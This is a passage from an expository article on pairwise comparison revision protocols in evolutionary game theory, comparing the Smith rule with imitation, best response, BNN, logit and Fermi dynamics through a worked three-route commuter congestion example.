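# Pairwise comparison revision protocols in evolutionary games: incentive properties and decentralised operation

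## Population games and agents who revise their strategies

Evolutionary game theory studies large populations whose members interact repeatedly and change their behaviour over time. It began in biology, where John Maynard Smith adapted game theory in the 1970s to explain why animals so often settle conflicts by ritual display, with natural selection taking the place of reasoning. Economists later noticed that nearly the same equations describe people who occasionally reconsider their choices, as Sandholm recounts in *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2007).

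A model of agents who revise their strategies has two parts, a game and a revision protocol. The game determines the payoff to each strategy. The revision protocol is the rule by which an agent decides, when given the opportunity, whether to change strategy and which one to adopt. Pairwise comparison protocols demand little of the agent, who considers a single alternative and may switch to it only if its current payoff is higher than that of the strategy in use.

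In a Nash equilibrium, the standard prediction of game theory, no player could gain by changing strategy alone. The usual argument for expecting players to be in one assumes that they understand the whole game and correctly foresee what everyone else will do. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, calls these assumptions "overly demanding" in many applications, especially those with many participants. That seems right for a city's commuters. Models of agents who revise their strategies are useful for studying whether agents with very little information, who don't try to anticipate one another, could still arrive at equilibrium.

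### A game with three routes

Take a town whose commuters choose each morning among three parallel roads to the same workplace. Write x₁, x₂ and x₃ for the shares of drivers on the three roads, so that the shares add up to one. The travel times in minutes are:

- route 1: 10 + 20x₁
- route 2: 15 + 10x₂
- route 3: 30 + 5x₃

Route 1 is quick when empty and clogs fast, while route 3 is slow whatever happens. A driver's payoff is minus the travel time.

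This is a population game, meaning a game among very many small agents in which each strategy's payoff depends on the shares of agents using each strategy. The list of shares, x = (x₁, x₂, x₃), is the population state. Formally, a population game is a continuous function F that assigns a payoff Fᵢ(x) to every strategy i at every state x. Here F₁(x) = −(10 + 20x₁), and so on. The agents have the same strategies and the same payoffs, so it matters how many of them take route 1 but not which ones. Commuters from several towns would need several populations, which mainly complicates the notation.

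The example is a simple case of the highway congestion model that Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten published in 1956. In the general model, routes may share stretches of road, and the delay on a route is the sum of the delays on its stretches. Other population games come from random matching. If agents meet in pairs to play rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the expected payoff to rock is the share of scissors players minus the share of paper players.

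A driver who changes route also changes the travel times, but only slightly. With N drivers, one switch moves the shares by 1/N, so among 1,000 drivers, one who joins route 1 adds 20/1,000 of a minute, or 1.2 seconds, to the trip. When travel times differ by several minutes, an agent can ignore this effect and treat the current payoffs as given. This argument requires payoffs to respond gradually to the state, and it would fail on a road where one extra car caused gridlock. *Differential Equation Approximations for Population Games using Elementary Probability* (Kara and Martins, 2023) therefore assumes that payoffs are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the change in payoffs is never more than some fixed multiple of the change in the state.

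### Its only equilibrium

In a population game, a Nash equilibrium is a state in which every strategy in use has the highest available payoff. In symbols, xᵢ > 0 implies Fᵢ(x) ≥ Fⱼ(x) for every j. All strategies in use must therefore pay the same, and unused ones may pay less. (Traffic researchers call such a state a Wardrop equilibrium.)

The three-route game has exactly one equilibrium. If anyone used route 3, that trip would take more than 30 minutes. Route 1 would be faster, because x₁ cannot exceed one and so 10 + 20x₁ is at most 30. Nobody therefore uses route 3 in equilibrium. Everyone cannot be on route 1 either, because it would take 30 minutes while the empty route 2 would take 15. If everyone were on route 2, it would take 25 minutes while the empty route 1 would take 10. Routes 1 and 2 must therefore both be in use and take equally long. Setting 10 + 20x₁ equal to 15 + 10(1 −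 x₁) gives x₁ = 0.5. The equilibrium is (0.5, 0.5, 0), where routes 1 and 2 each take 20 minutes and route 3 would take 30.

Equilibrium depends on individual incentives, so it need not give the best result for the town. If about 42 per cent of drivers took route 1 and the rest route 2, the average trip would be slightly shorter, at 19.8 minutes. But drivers on route 2 would then have a reason to switch, because their trip would take 20.8 minutes and the trip on route 1 only 18.3.

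Every population game has at least one Nash equilibrium. The general proof uses a fixed-point theorem to establish that an equilibrium exists, but it doesn't describe how a population could reach one. Sandholm remarks in the 2015 chapter that simply assuming equilibrium play is least convincing when proving existence takes the full power of such a theorem.

Suppose the drivers instead start at (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The three trips take 14, 17 and 33 minutes, and three drivers in five are on the slowest road. If all of them switched to route 1, the fastest, on the same morning, the state would become (0.8, 0.2, 0). Route 1 would then take 26 minutes, while route 2 would still take 17. To choose well, each driver who switched would have had to guess what the others were about to do, and the others would have faced the same problem.

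### Alarm clocks and switch rates

Evolutionary models avoid this guessing by having agents take turns revising their strategies. They assume what Sandholm calls inertia, meaning that agents reconsider only occasionally, and myopia, meaning that when they do, they look at current conditions without forecasting. Each assumption makes the other more reasonable. If few people are changing route at any given time, a road that is quick today will probably be quick tomorrow, so agents lose little by not forecasting.

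Models usually represent inertia by giving each agent a random alarm clock and letting the agent revise only when it rings. The rings follow a Poisson process with rate R. The times between them are independent and exponentially distributed, so the clock rings R times per unit of time on average, and the chance of a ring in the next minute does not depend on when the last one occurred. Different agents' clocks are independent, so the probability that two ring at the same instant is zero. Agents therefore revise one at a time, and each switch lowers one strategy's share by 1/N and raises another's by the same amount.

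The clock can represent real events. In an example from Kara and Martins (2021), in *Pairwise Comparison Evolutionary Dynamics with Strategy-Dependent Revision Rates*, each agent runs a machine with a part that fails at random, and reconsiders which manufacturer to buy from whenever the part breaks. The main results do not depend on Poisson timing, though other timings need their own analysis. In the basic model of Benaïm and Weibull (2003), from *Deterministic Approximation of Stochastic Evolution in Games*, one randomly drawn agent revises at fixed intervals, and the qualitative conclusions carry over to Poisson clocks.

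What happens at a ring is up to the revision protocol. It takes the current payoffs and the current state and returns a table of switch rates. The entry ρᵢⱼ is the rate at which an agent using strategy i switches to strategy j. Suppose, purely for illustration, that at the state (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) some protocol yields these rates per day:

| | to route 1 | to route 2 | to route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
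| from route 1 | – | 0 | 0 |
| from route 2 | 0.1 | – | 0 |
| from route 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – |

When the clock of an agent using strategy i rings, the agent switches to strategy j with probability ρᵢⱼ/R, the switch rate divided by the clock rate, and otherwise keeps i. If clocks ring once a day on average, a driver on route 3 whose clock rings moves to route 1 with probability 0.3, moves to route 2 with probability 0.2 and stays with probability 0.5. If clocks ring only once every four days on average, then R = 0.25 and the same switch rates would give 1.2 and 0.8, which cannot be the probabilities of the two moves because they sum to more than 1. R must therefore be at least as large as the sum of ρᵢⱼ over all j other than i, for every strategy i and at every state the population could reach.

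Any R above that minimum gives the same average flow of drivers, because doubling R doubles the number of rings and halves the chance that a driver switches at each one.

The rates in the table must change as payoffs change. If they stayed fixed, they would keep moving drivers from route 2 to route 1 at equilibrium, even though both trips take 20 minutes. A protocol is a function that recomputes the rates as conditions change. The Smith rule, for instance, sets each rate equal to the payoff gain when there is one and to zero otherwise. Most protocols in the literature, including this one, use no information about the game except current payoffs and perhaps current shares, so agents who follow them never need to work out how long a road would take if traffic were different.

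### The mean dynamic

Individual switches are random, but simple counting gives their expected effect on the population over a short time dt, starting from state x.

1. There are N clocks, each ringing at rate R, so the population can expect NR dt rings.
2. A share xᵢ of the agents use strategy i, so Nxᵢ R dt of the rings go to them.
3. Each of these rings leads to a switch to j with probability ρᵢⱼ/R. The expected number of switches from i to j is therefore Nxᵢρᵢⱼ dt, and R has dropped out.
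4. Dividing by N turns numbers of agents into shares: the expected share moving from i to j is xᵢρᵢⱼ dt.

Strategy i gains the agents who arrive from every other strategy and loses those who leave for any other. With both sums running over all strategies j other than i, this gives

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼρⱼᵢ − xᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ

The sum before the minus sign is the inflow to strategy i. For each other strategy j, it adds the share of agents using j times the rate at which they switch to i. The term after the minus sign is the outflow, the share using i times the total rate at which those agents switch away. This differential equation is the mean dynamic of the protocol in the game.

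With the illustrative table, route 1 gains 0.6 × 0.3 from route 3 and 0.2 × 0.1 from route 2 and loses no drivers, so its share grows at 0.20 per day. Route 2 gains 0.6 × 0.2 and loses 0.2 × 0.1, for a net gain of 0.10. Route 3 loses 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.30. The three changes sum to zero because every driver who leaves one route joins another. After a tenth of a day, the state is roughly (0.22, 0.21, 0.57) and the travel times are 14.4, 17.1 and 32.85 minutes, so the payoffs used by the protocol are slightly different. The mean dynamic repeats this loop continuously, from state to payoffs to switch rates and back to the state.

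No strategy's share can turn negative, because a strategy without users has no outflow. If payoffs and switch rates are both Lipschitz continuous, the equation has exactly one solution from each starting state, so a starting state such as (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) determines the population's later path.

The equation leaves out much about individuals, so many different agent-level models can share one mean dynamic, as the textbook chapter *Part V. Agent-based models vs ODE models* points out. In one model by Benaïm and Weibull, agents dissatisfied with their own payoff copy a random other agent without looking at that agent's payoff. In another, agents compare payoffs before copying. Under suitable assumptions about how dissatisfied or hesitant agents are, the two models yield the same equation, except that one runs twice as fast. An observer who saw only how the shares move therefore could not tell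 which rule the agents were using.

### How well the equation describes a finite population

The mean dynamic gives the exact expected direction of motion for any population size N. Kara and Martins show this by dividing the expected change in the state at the next revision by the expected wait until that revision. The result is the right-hand side of the equation, with no additional term in N. The equation omits random variation around this expectation.

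In a large population, the random variation averages out. Many rings occur during a short interval, but each can move the state by only 1/N, so the state barely changes. The agents who revise in that interval therefore face nearly the same payoffs and choose with nearly the same probabilities, and by the law of large numbers their combined movement is close to its expected value. Kara and Martins derive a variance bound proportional to 1/N, so having a hundred times as many drivers cuts the bound on the typical random deviation to a tenth.

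A theorem that Thomas Kurtz proved in 1970 makes this precise. For any fixed time span T and tolerance ε, the probability that the population stays within ε of the solution of the mean dynamic throughout that span approaches one as N grows, provided that both start from (nearly) the same state. For discrete-time models where several agents may revise in the same period, the same textbook chapter adds the condition that the probability of revising in any one period be low.

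Benaïm and Weibull prove that, once the population size N is large, the probability of straying further than ε falls exponentially with N, at a rate of the form e^(−cε²N). The formula in their appendix shows that c shrinks roughly exponentially as the time span T grows, so the bound weakens quickly over longer spans, although the wording of their lemma suggests that c is the same for every T. Kara and Martins derive a bound with every constant written out, using only undergraduate probability, but it is more useful for teaching than as a practical guide. With the time span and all the model's constants set to one and a tolerance of 0.1, their formula applies only to populations above about 420 million. The threshold is this high because the method of proof is very cautious, so it gives no reason to think that a town of 50,000 drivers behaves differently.

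The guarantee does not hold over infinite time. Sandholm notes that if every switch rate is positive at every state, the finite population can get from any state to any other and so will visit all of them infinitely often, including states far from the solution. This argument does not apply to a protocol that never moves anyone to a worse-paying strategy, but finite populations can depart from the equation in other ways. Benaïm and Weibull observe that if agents only copy strategies that others are using, and users of every strategy sometimes abandon it, the population eventually settles on a single strategy and stays there permanently, even if the mean dynamic would have kept all the strategies in use.

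Benaïm and Weibull show that, in the long run, a large population spends almost all of its time near the states to which solutions of the mean dynamic keep returning. These include the rest points, where the expected movement is zero, and any closed loops. They also show that once the solution comes within the pull of an attractor (a set of states that draws in every solution starting nearby), the finite population will very probably approach it too, and then stay close for a time that grows exponentially with N. Departures can be so rare that they hardly matter in practice. Sandholm argues in the 2007 survey that, except over very long horizons, modellers may do better to follow the deterministic path from the actual starting point than to ask which equilibrium is selected in the infinite limit.

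The commuter problem thus reduces to a question about a differential equation. If solutions from every starting state lead to (0.5, 0.5, 0), a large population of drivers will spend nearly all its time close to that split, even though no driver predicts anything. Whether solutions lead there depends on the protocol. If the illustrative table had stayed fixed regardless of traffic, the mean dynamic would have moved every driver to route 1 and kept them there, with a 30-minute trip to work, even though an empty road would take 15 minutes.

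## The pairwise comparison rule and its rivals

A pairwise comparison protocol makes each switch rate depend on the difference between two payoffs. Let pᵢ stand for the current payoff to strategy i, so that pᵢ = Fᵢ(x) in a population game. The switch rate from i to j is

ρᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ(pⱼ − pᵢ)

where each φᵢⱼ is a function that converts a payoff gain d into a rate. These functions must meet two conditions:

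- Sign preservation: φᵢⱼ(d) is positive when d is positive, and zero when d is zero or negative.
- Lipschitz continuity: φᵢⱼ(d) changes gradually with d, in the same sense as payoffs do with the state.

Sign preservation gives agents some chance of moving to every strategy with a higher payoff than their current one, even if it is only slightly better or nobody uses it. Lipschitz continuity excludes, for instance, a rule under which agents switch at rate 1 whenever the alternative has a higher payoff, because the rate would jump from 0 to 1 as the payoff gain rose above zero.

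The simplest case is the Smith rule, ρᵢⱼ = [pⱼ − pᵢ]₊, where the bracket with the plus sign equals the quantity inside it when that is positive, and zero otherwise. Putting this into the general equation for the mean dynamic gives the Smith dynamic:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xⱼ[pᵢ − pⱼ]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ [pⱼ − pᵢ]₊

Smith's *The Stability of a Dynamic Model of Traffic Assignment* (1984) introduced the rule in transport science to describe drivers who keep moving to routes with lower travel costs. Sandholm's *Pairwise Comparison Dynamics and Evolutionary Foundations for Nash Equilibrium* (2009) generalised it to the whole class of pairwise comparison rules, since its useful properties don't depend on the exact formula.

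Definitions of the class vary in strictness. The strictest one cited here, in *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Evolutionary Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2010), uses a single function φ for every pair of strategies and requires it to rise from zero with a positive slope. A rule whose rate is the square of the gain satisfies sign preservation but not this definition, because its slope at zero is zero. *Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs* (Jeng and Martins, 2026) is more permissive. It lets the switch rate from i to j depend on the payoffs to all strategies, provided that the rate is positive exactly when j's payoff exceeds i's. All the definitions share the sign condition. But under the permissive one an agent might need to know every payoff, so the claim that pairwise comparison requires only two payoffs holds for the narrower form, φᵢⱼ(pⱼ − pᵢ).

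### One driver's revision

Taken literally, the Smith rule would have a driver who could save 19 minutes switch at a rate of 19 times per day, which is far too often for a commuter. Multiplying every rate by the same constant changes only the speed of the process, so a modeller can choose a realistic scale. Suppose each driver's clock rings once a day on average, and at each ring the probability of switching to a given route is 0.01 for every minute it would save. At the starting state (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), routes 1, 2 and 3 take 14, 17 and 33 minutes. A revision by a driver on route 3 could go as follows.

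1. The clock rings. The driver's own trip currently takes 33 minutes.
2. The driver picks one of the other two routes at random, each with probability 1/2. Say it is route 1.
3. The driver finds out that route 1 takes 14 minutes and would save 19.
4. The driver switches with probability 0.38, which is 0.02 for each minute saved, and otherwise keeps to route 3 until the next ring.

The probability in the last step is 0.02 per minute rather than 0.01 because each route comes up only half the time. Overall, the driver moves to route 1 with probability 0.19. For route 2, which would save 16 minutes, the same calculation gives 0.16. The driver stays on route 3 with the remaining probability, 0.65.

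A driver on route 2 whose clock rings moves to route 1 with probability 0.03 and never moves to route 3. A driver on route 1 stays, whichever candidate comes up. The scale is permissible for this game because the total probability of leaving a route is at most 0.45, which occurs when everyone is on route 3 and the possible savings are 25 and 20 minutes.

The driver on route 3 doesn't look for the fastest road. If route 2 comes up at the second step, the driver may take it without checking route 1. The driver would then need another ring and some luck to save the remaining three minutes.

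For a nonlinear example, suppose a driver considering a route that would save d minutes switches to it with probability 1 − e^(−d/10). This probability rises steeply at first and then levels off, as it might for people who care whether a saving is worth having but not much about its exact size. Drivers switch for savings of 3, 16 and 19 minutes with probabilities of 26, 80 and 85 per cent, compared with 6, 32 and 38 per cent under the scaled Smith rule, so small gains count for more relative to large ones. The population still moves in almost the same direction from the starting state. Under both rules, route 1 receives about 57 per cent of the net flow out of route 3, and route 2 receives the rest.

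The subscripts on φᵢⱼ allow each pair of strategies to have its own function. Kara and Martins use this freedom to let the clock rate differ between strategies. In their example, machine owners reconsider their supplier whenever a part breaks, so owners of unreliable parts revise more often. The same payoff gain then produces a higher switch rate out of an unreliable brand than out of a reliable one. Some convergence theorems exclude this by assuming impartiality, under which the function may depend on the candidate strategy but not on the current one.

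### Imitation

The main rivals of the pairwise comparison rule differ from it in where the agent gets a candidate strategy or in the payoff the agent compares that strategy against.

Pairwise proportional imitation changes only the source of the candidate. A revising driver meets another driver at random and asks about that driver's route. If the route is faster, the first driver copies it with a probability proportional to the time saved. The switch rate is

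ρᵢⱼ = xⱼ[pⱼ − pᵢ]₊

which is the Smith rate multiplied by the share of agents already using j. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of Dominated Strategies Under Imitation Dynamics*, describe the two rules as processes with the same second step. In the first step, an agent using the Smith rule picks a strategy uniformly from a list, whereas an imitator meets a user of strategy j with probability xⱼ. At the starting state, three in five of the people whom a driver might meet are on route 3. A route 3 driver who relies on such meetings will therefore learn nothing useful from most of them.

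The factor xⱼ makes the mean dynamic much simpler. Under imitation, the flow from j to i is xⱼxᵢ[pᵢ − pⱼ]₊ and the flow back is xᵢxⱼ[pⱼ − pᵢ]₊. At most one of the two brackets is positive, so the net flow from j to i is xᵢxⱼ(pᵢ − pⱼ). Summing over all j, and using the fact that the shares add up to one, gives

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(pᵢ − p̄)

where p̄ = Σⱼ xⱼpⱼ is the average payoff in the population. This is the replicator dynamic, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978 as a model of natural selection and which is still the best-known equation in evolutionary game theory. The Smith dynamic doesn't simplify in this way, because its flow from j to i contains only xⱼ and its flow back contains only xᵢ.

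Agents can produce the replicator dynamic with even less information. Suppose each driver copies the route of a randomly met driver at a rate equal to their own current travel time, without learning the other driver's time. A driver on route 3 then copies at rate 33 and one on route 1 at rate 14. Many of these switches are mistakes, since drivers on route 1 sometimes copy drivers on route 3. But drivers on slow routes switch more often, and on balance the shares move exactly as they do under pairwise proportional imitation. Economists call this rule imitation driven by dissatisfaction.

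Whatever the details, an imitator can never take up a strategy that nobody is using.

### Best response and comparison with the average

Under the best response rule, an agent whose clock rings switches to the strategy with the highest current payoff. At the starting state this is route 1, so every driver on route 2 or 3 whose clock rings moves there. With one ring per unit of time, the state changes at the rate (0.8, −0.2, −0.6).

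With two strategies, the best response rule differs from pairwise comparison only in the jump in its switch rate, because the better strategy is also the best one. With three or more, it also violates sign preservation, as Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski (2024) point out in a footnote in *The Emergence of Chaos in Population Game Dynamics Induced by Comparisons*. Route 2 would save a route 3 driver 16 minutes, but the switch rate from 3 to 2 is zero because route 1 would save 19.

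Comparison with the population average has an older pedigree. George Brown and John von Neumann introduced its dynamic in 1950 for symmetric zero-sum games, and John Nash used a discrete-time version in 1951 in a short proof that equilibria exist. Economists call it the Brown-von Neumann-Nash dynamic, or BNN. The agent picks a candidate from the list, as under the Smith rule, but compares its payoff with the average payoff in the population:

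ρᵢⱼ = [pⱼ − p̄]₊

The mean dynamic is dxᵢ/dt = [pᵢ − p̄]₊ − xᵢ Σⱼ [pⱼ − p̄]₊.

This switch rate does not depend on the agent's current payoff, so agents can switch to a worse strategy. At the starting state, the average trip takes 26 minutes. Route 2 takes 17 minutes, 9 less than the average, so drivers on every other route switch to it at rate 9. These include drivers on route 1, whose trip will then take three minutes longer. Drivers on route 3 switch to route 1 at rate 12 instead of the Smith rule's 19, because the rate is based on the average trip time, not their own much longer one. Hofbauer and Sandholm consider pairwise comparison more realistic because an agent's decision depends on its own payoff and the agent doesn't need to know the average.

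### The same state under three rules

The formulas give different movements from the same starting point. Under the Smith rule at (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), route 1 gains 0.6 × 19 from route 3 and 0.2 × 3 from route 2, for a total of 12. Route 2 gains 0.6 × 16 from route 3 and loses 0.2 × 3 to route 1, for a net gain of 9. Route 3 loses 0.6 × (19 + 16), or 21.

Routes 1 and 2 are 12 and 9 minutes faster than the 26-minute average. When drivers compare routes with the average, route 1 gains 0.8 × 12 from drivers on the other routes and loses 0.2 × 9 to route 2, a net gain of 7.8. Route 2 gains 0.8 × 9 and loses 0.2 × 12 to route 1, a net gain of 4.8. Route 3 loses 0.6 × (12 + 9), or 12.6. Under imitation, each route's change is its share multiplied by the difference between its payoff and the average, which gives 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 for route 1, 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 for route 2 and 0.6 × (−7) = −4.2 for route 3.

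The table adds a second state, (0, 0.4, 0.6), in which nobody uses route 1. The trips there take 10, 19 and 33 minutes.

| Rule | Movement at (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | Movement at (0, 0.4, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Smith rule | +12, +9, −21 | +17.4, +4.8, −22.2 |
| Comparison with the average (BNN) | +7.8, +4.8, −12.6 | +17.4, −1.9, −15.5 |
| Pairwise proportional imitation (replicator) | +2.4, +1.8, −4.2 | 0, +3.4, −3.4 |

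These figures assume that a gain of one minute produces a switch rate of one. With the commuters' switch rate of 0.01 per minute gained, the first entry for the Smith rule means that the share on route 1 grows by 0.12 per day.

Mertikopoulos and Viossat note that if an agent picks uniformly from a list of N strategies, the Smith rate should carry a factor of 1/N, which the usual formula omits because it affects only the time scale. With three routes, this factor would reduce the table's Smith movement at the starting state to (4, 3, −7) and its BNN movement to (2.6, 1.6, −4.2). Imitation would still be slower than the Smith rule at this state, but by much less than in the table.

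At the starting state, imitation and the Smith rule move the population in exactly the same direction. Every profitable switch leads to route 1 or route 2, which happen to have the same share, 0.2, so imitation multiplies every flow by the same factor.

At the second state, route 1 is empty and would take only 10 minutes. Its traffic grows at a rate of 17.4 under the Smith rule, but under imitation it stays empty because there is nobody on it to copy. Imitating drivers keep leaving route 3 for route 2 until almost everyone is on route 2 and spends 25 minutes getting to work.

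Imitation could start if a few drivers were already on route 1, but it would be slow. If one driver in a thousand were on route 1, its share would grow a thousand times faster under the Smith rule than under imitation. BNN also sends drivers to route 1 when it is empty, but so many of them leave route 2 that it loses drivers overall, even though it is more than eight minutes faster than the average trip.

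### What the agents need to know

A rule that leads to equilibrium would be of little interest as a model of simple agents if it required them to know things they could not plausibly find out. Sandholm therefore sorts protocols by the information an agent must have at the moment of revision. There are four broad classes:

- one payoff, either that of the current strategy or that of the candidate
- two payoffs, those of the current strategy and the candidate
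- the payoffs to all strategies
- payoffs together with the shares of agents using the strategies

An agent using imitation driven by dissatisfaction needs to know one payoff, while an agent using pairwise proportional imitation or the Smith rule needs to know two. Random meetings produce the factor xⱼ in the imitation formula, so agents don't need to know the shares, and Sandholm doesn't count such a meeting as an informational burden. Under best response, an agent needs to know all the payoffs to identify the best strategy. Comparison with the average belongs to the most demanding class. To work out that the average trip takes 26 minutes, a driver would need to know all three travel times and how many people were on each road. A central planner could announce the average, but then the agents would depend on the planner.

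Sandholm's second requirement is that protocols be continuous. A small change in payoffs shouldn't produce a large change in behaviour, because agents in a large population can hardly detect it, and the casual decision-makers in these models wouldn't make the effort to.

The three-route game shows how the best response rule fails this test. At (0.501, 0.499, 0), close to equilibrium, route 2 is faster by 1.8 seconds, and every driver whose clock rings chooses it. At (0.499, 0.501, 0), route 1 is faster by the same amount, and they all choose route 1. Nobody could reliably perceive the difference that causes this reversal. Under the scaled Smith rule, a saving of 1.8 seconds leads to a switch with probability 0.0003.

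When switch rates jump, the mean dynamic can also have more than one solution from the same starting state. In the 2015 chapter, Sandholm considers games in which agents want to match one another's choices, starting from an equilibrium where several choices are in use and have equal payoffs. Under the best response dynamic, the population may stay there for good, leave at once for a state where everyone makes the same choice, or leave after a delay of any length. All of these are solutions, so the equation alone does not determine which one occurs.

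The logit rule smooths the best response rule. An agent chooses strategy j with probability proportional to e^(pⱼ/η), where η measures how noisy the choice is. At the starting state, with η equal to five minutes, a revising driver chooses the three routes with probabilities of about 0.64, 0.35 and 0.01. But the agent still needs all the payoffs, and at every state some agents choose badly. Even at the equilibrium (0.5, 0.5, 0), about 6 per cent of revising drivers would take route 3 and add ten minutes to their trip. The population therefore drifts away from the equilibrium and settles nearby.

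| Rule | Information needed | Continuous? | Can agents adopt unused strategies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation driven by dissatisfaction | one payoff | yes | no |
| Pairwise proportional imitation | two payoffs | yes | no |
| Smith rule and other pairwise comparison | two payoffs | yes | yes |
| Best response | all payoffs | no | yes |
| Logit | all payoffs | yes | yes |
| Comparison with the average (BNN) | payoffs and shares | yes | yes |

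Of the rules in the table, only pairwise comparison combines modest information requirements, continuity and access to unused strategies. To have access to unused strategies, agents must get candidates from somewhere other than the people they meet, which excludes pure imitation. They also need a payoff to compare with the candidate's. Finding the best available payoff means checking every strategy, and always choosing exactly the best one makes behaviour change discontinuously. Calculating the average payoff requires knowing the share of agents using each strategy. Only an agent's own current payoff takes almost no effort to obtain, because the agent is already receiving it.

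These three features are not enough without sign preservation. Suppose drivers left their route at a rate equal to its travel time and picked a new one from the list at random. They would need to know only one payoff, their behaviour would be continuous and they could reach empty roads. But they would keep switching at equilibrium, some of them to the 30-minute route 3, so the mean dynamic would not come to rest at the equilibrium. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem because drivers switch only to faster routes.

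To gain this advantage over imitation, agents who choose candidates directly must know which strategies are available, a requirement that the four information classes leave out. A newcomer to the town who has never heard of route 1 can't consider it, but under imitation could learn about it from a driver who uses it. Bielawski and colleagues therefore present direct choice as an assumption for settings in which agents know the full set of strategies. The newcomer would also need a way to learn the travel time on a road that nobody is using.

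How much the advantage over best response matters also depends on the setting. Kara and Martins assume that agents can see all payoffs, but not the mechanism that generates them or what other agents are doing. In that setting, finding the best payoff takes little more information than comparing two, so the main argument for pairwise comparison is its continuity.

Agents don't have to choose between imitating and consulting a list. Jeng and Martins think it unrealistic to expect a whole population to stick to one kind of rule, and give the example

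ρᵢⱼ = xⱼ[pⱼ − pᵢ]₊ + 0.01[pⱼ − pᵢ]₊

in which agents nearly always imitate but occasionally consider a strategy directly. At (0, 0.4, 0.6), where pure imitation leaves route 1 empty for ever, this mixture makes its share grow at 0.174. That is a hundredth of the Smith rate, but it is enough to give later imitators someone to copy. As Sandholm stresses in the 2009 paper, such a mixture asks no more information of the agents than imitation did, at least when that imitation already involved comparing two payoffs.

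### A different process with the same name

In biology and physics, "pairwise comparison" usually refers to something else. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, gave the name to a process for finite populations in which two randomly chosen individuals compare payoffs and one may take over the other's strategy. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, call the two a focal individual and a role model. The focal individual, whose payoff is p_f, copies the role model, whose payoff is p_r, with probability

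1 / (1 + e^(−β(p_r − p_f)))

Physicists call this formula the Fermi function. The parameter β, which corresponds to an inverse temperature, sets how strongly payoffs affect the outcome. When β is zero, the focal individual copies the role model with probability one half regardless of payoffs. As β tends to infinity, the probability of copying approaches one if the role model has the higher payoff and zero if it has the lower payoff.

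This rule is imitative and differs from the pairwise comparison protocols of economics in two ways. The candidate strategy always comes from another individual, so a strategy that has died out cannot return unless the modeller adds mutation. Also, for any finite β, individuals sometimes copy a strategy with a lower payoff, which violates sign preservation. With β equal to 0.1 per minute, a driver on route 3 who met a driver on route 1 at the starting state would copy the faster route with probability 0.87. If the route 1 driver were the one revising, that driver would copy the slower route with probability 0.13.

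Such mistakes can decide the outcome in a small population. Traulsen and colleagues study 20 individuals playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which defecting always yields a higher payoff than cooperating. With their payoffs, a defector is always 21 points ahead of a cooperator. If half the population cooperates at the start and β is 0.01, their formula gives about an 11 per cent chance that cooperation takes over completely. If β is 0.1, the chance is less than one in a billion. Under a sign-preserving rule it would be zero, because no defector would ever become a cooperator.

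In a large population the mistakes largely cancel out. For two strategies A and B, with a share x using A, the Fermi process has the mean dynamic

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(β(p_A − p_B)/2)

so the better strategy always gains on balance. For small β, the hyperbolic tangent is close to the quantity inside it, and the equation becomes the replicator dynamic at a different speed. But the factors x and 1 − x remain for every β, including the limit in which individuals make no mistakes. A population that all uses A therefore stays there, however well B would pay.

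Both meanings are in current use. In *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026), "pairwise-comparison updating" means imitating a random neighbour on a network with a probability given by the Fermi function. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) uses "pairwise comparison rule" for the same kind of imitation without a network. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by calling the biologists' process "Fermi imitation dynamics". Economists' terms are not much more consistent. Sandholm's 2015 chapter has a category called "imitation via pairwise comparisons", which includes pairwise proportional imitation, while Bielawski and colleagues reserve "pairwise comparison protocol" for the Smith rule and call the wider sign-preserving class innovative. The formula is a safer guide than the name. A rule is imitative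 if the switch rate to strategy j contains the factor xⱼ, or if the text says that agents copy someone they meet.

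## Nash stationarity and positive correlation

Two properties of the mean dynamic connect a revision protocol, which describes one agent's behaviour, to Nash equilibrium, a condition on the whole population. The right-hand side of the mean dynamic, Vᵢ(x), is the rate at which strategy i's share changes at state x, and V(x) is the list of these rates.

- Nash stationarity: V(x) = 0 if and only if x is a Nash equilibrium.
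- Positive correlation: whenever V(x) ≠ 0, the sum Σᵢ Fᵢ(x)Vᵢ(x) is positive.

Nash stationarity means that the expected change in the population is zero at the Nash equilibria and nowhere else. Positive correlation means that whenever the expected change is not zero, agents on balance move towards strategies with higher payoffs. A protocol has these properties only if they hold in every population game.

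The sum in the second definition, called the correlation sum here, measures correlation in the ordinary statistical sense. Agents who leave one strategy join another, so the growth rates Vᵢ add up to zero. Their covariance with the payoffs, counting each strategy once, is therefore the correlation sum divided by the number of strategies. At the commuters' starting state (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), the payoffs are −14, −17 and −33, and under the Smith rule the shares change at rates of 12, 9 and −21. The correlation sum is −168 − 153 + 693 = 372. Adding the same amount to every payoff does not change the sum, so it can also be computed from the minutes that routes 1 and 2 save compared with route 3: 19 × 12 + 16 × 9 = 372.

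Positive correlation restricts the population's overall movement but leaves individual strategies a lot of freedom. At (0, 0.6, 0.4), the trips take 10, 21 and 32 minutes, and the average driver spends 25.4 minutes on the road. Route 2 is faster than average, but it shrinks under the Smith rule because it gains 4.4 from route 3 and loses 6.6 to route 1. The correlation sum is still positive, at 314.6. Sandholm calls the condition "as weak a condition as one could hope to be useful". Geometrically, it requires only that the direction of movement make an acute angle with the payoff vector.

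### The two halves of Nash stationarity

Nash stationarity has two requirements. One is that the population stays put at every Nash equilibrium. This excludes rules such as the logit rule, whose noise keeps sending a few drivers from (0.5, 0.5, 0) to route 3 even though none of them could do better by switching.

The other requirement is that the population rests only at Nash equilibria. This excludes rules under which a population stops changing while some members could still gain by switching.

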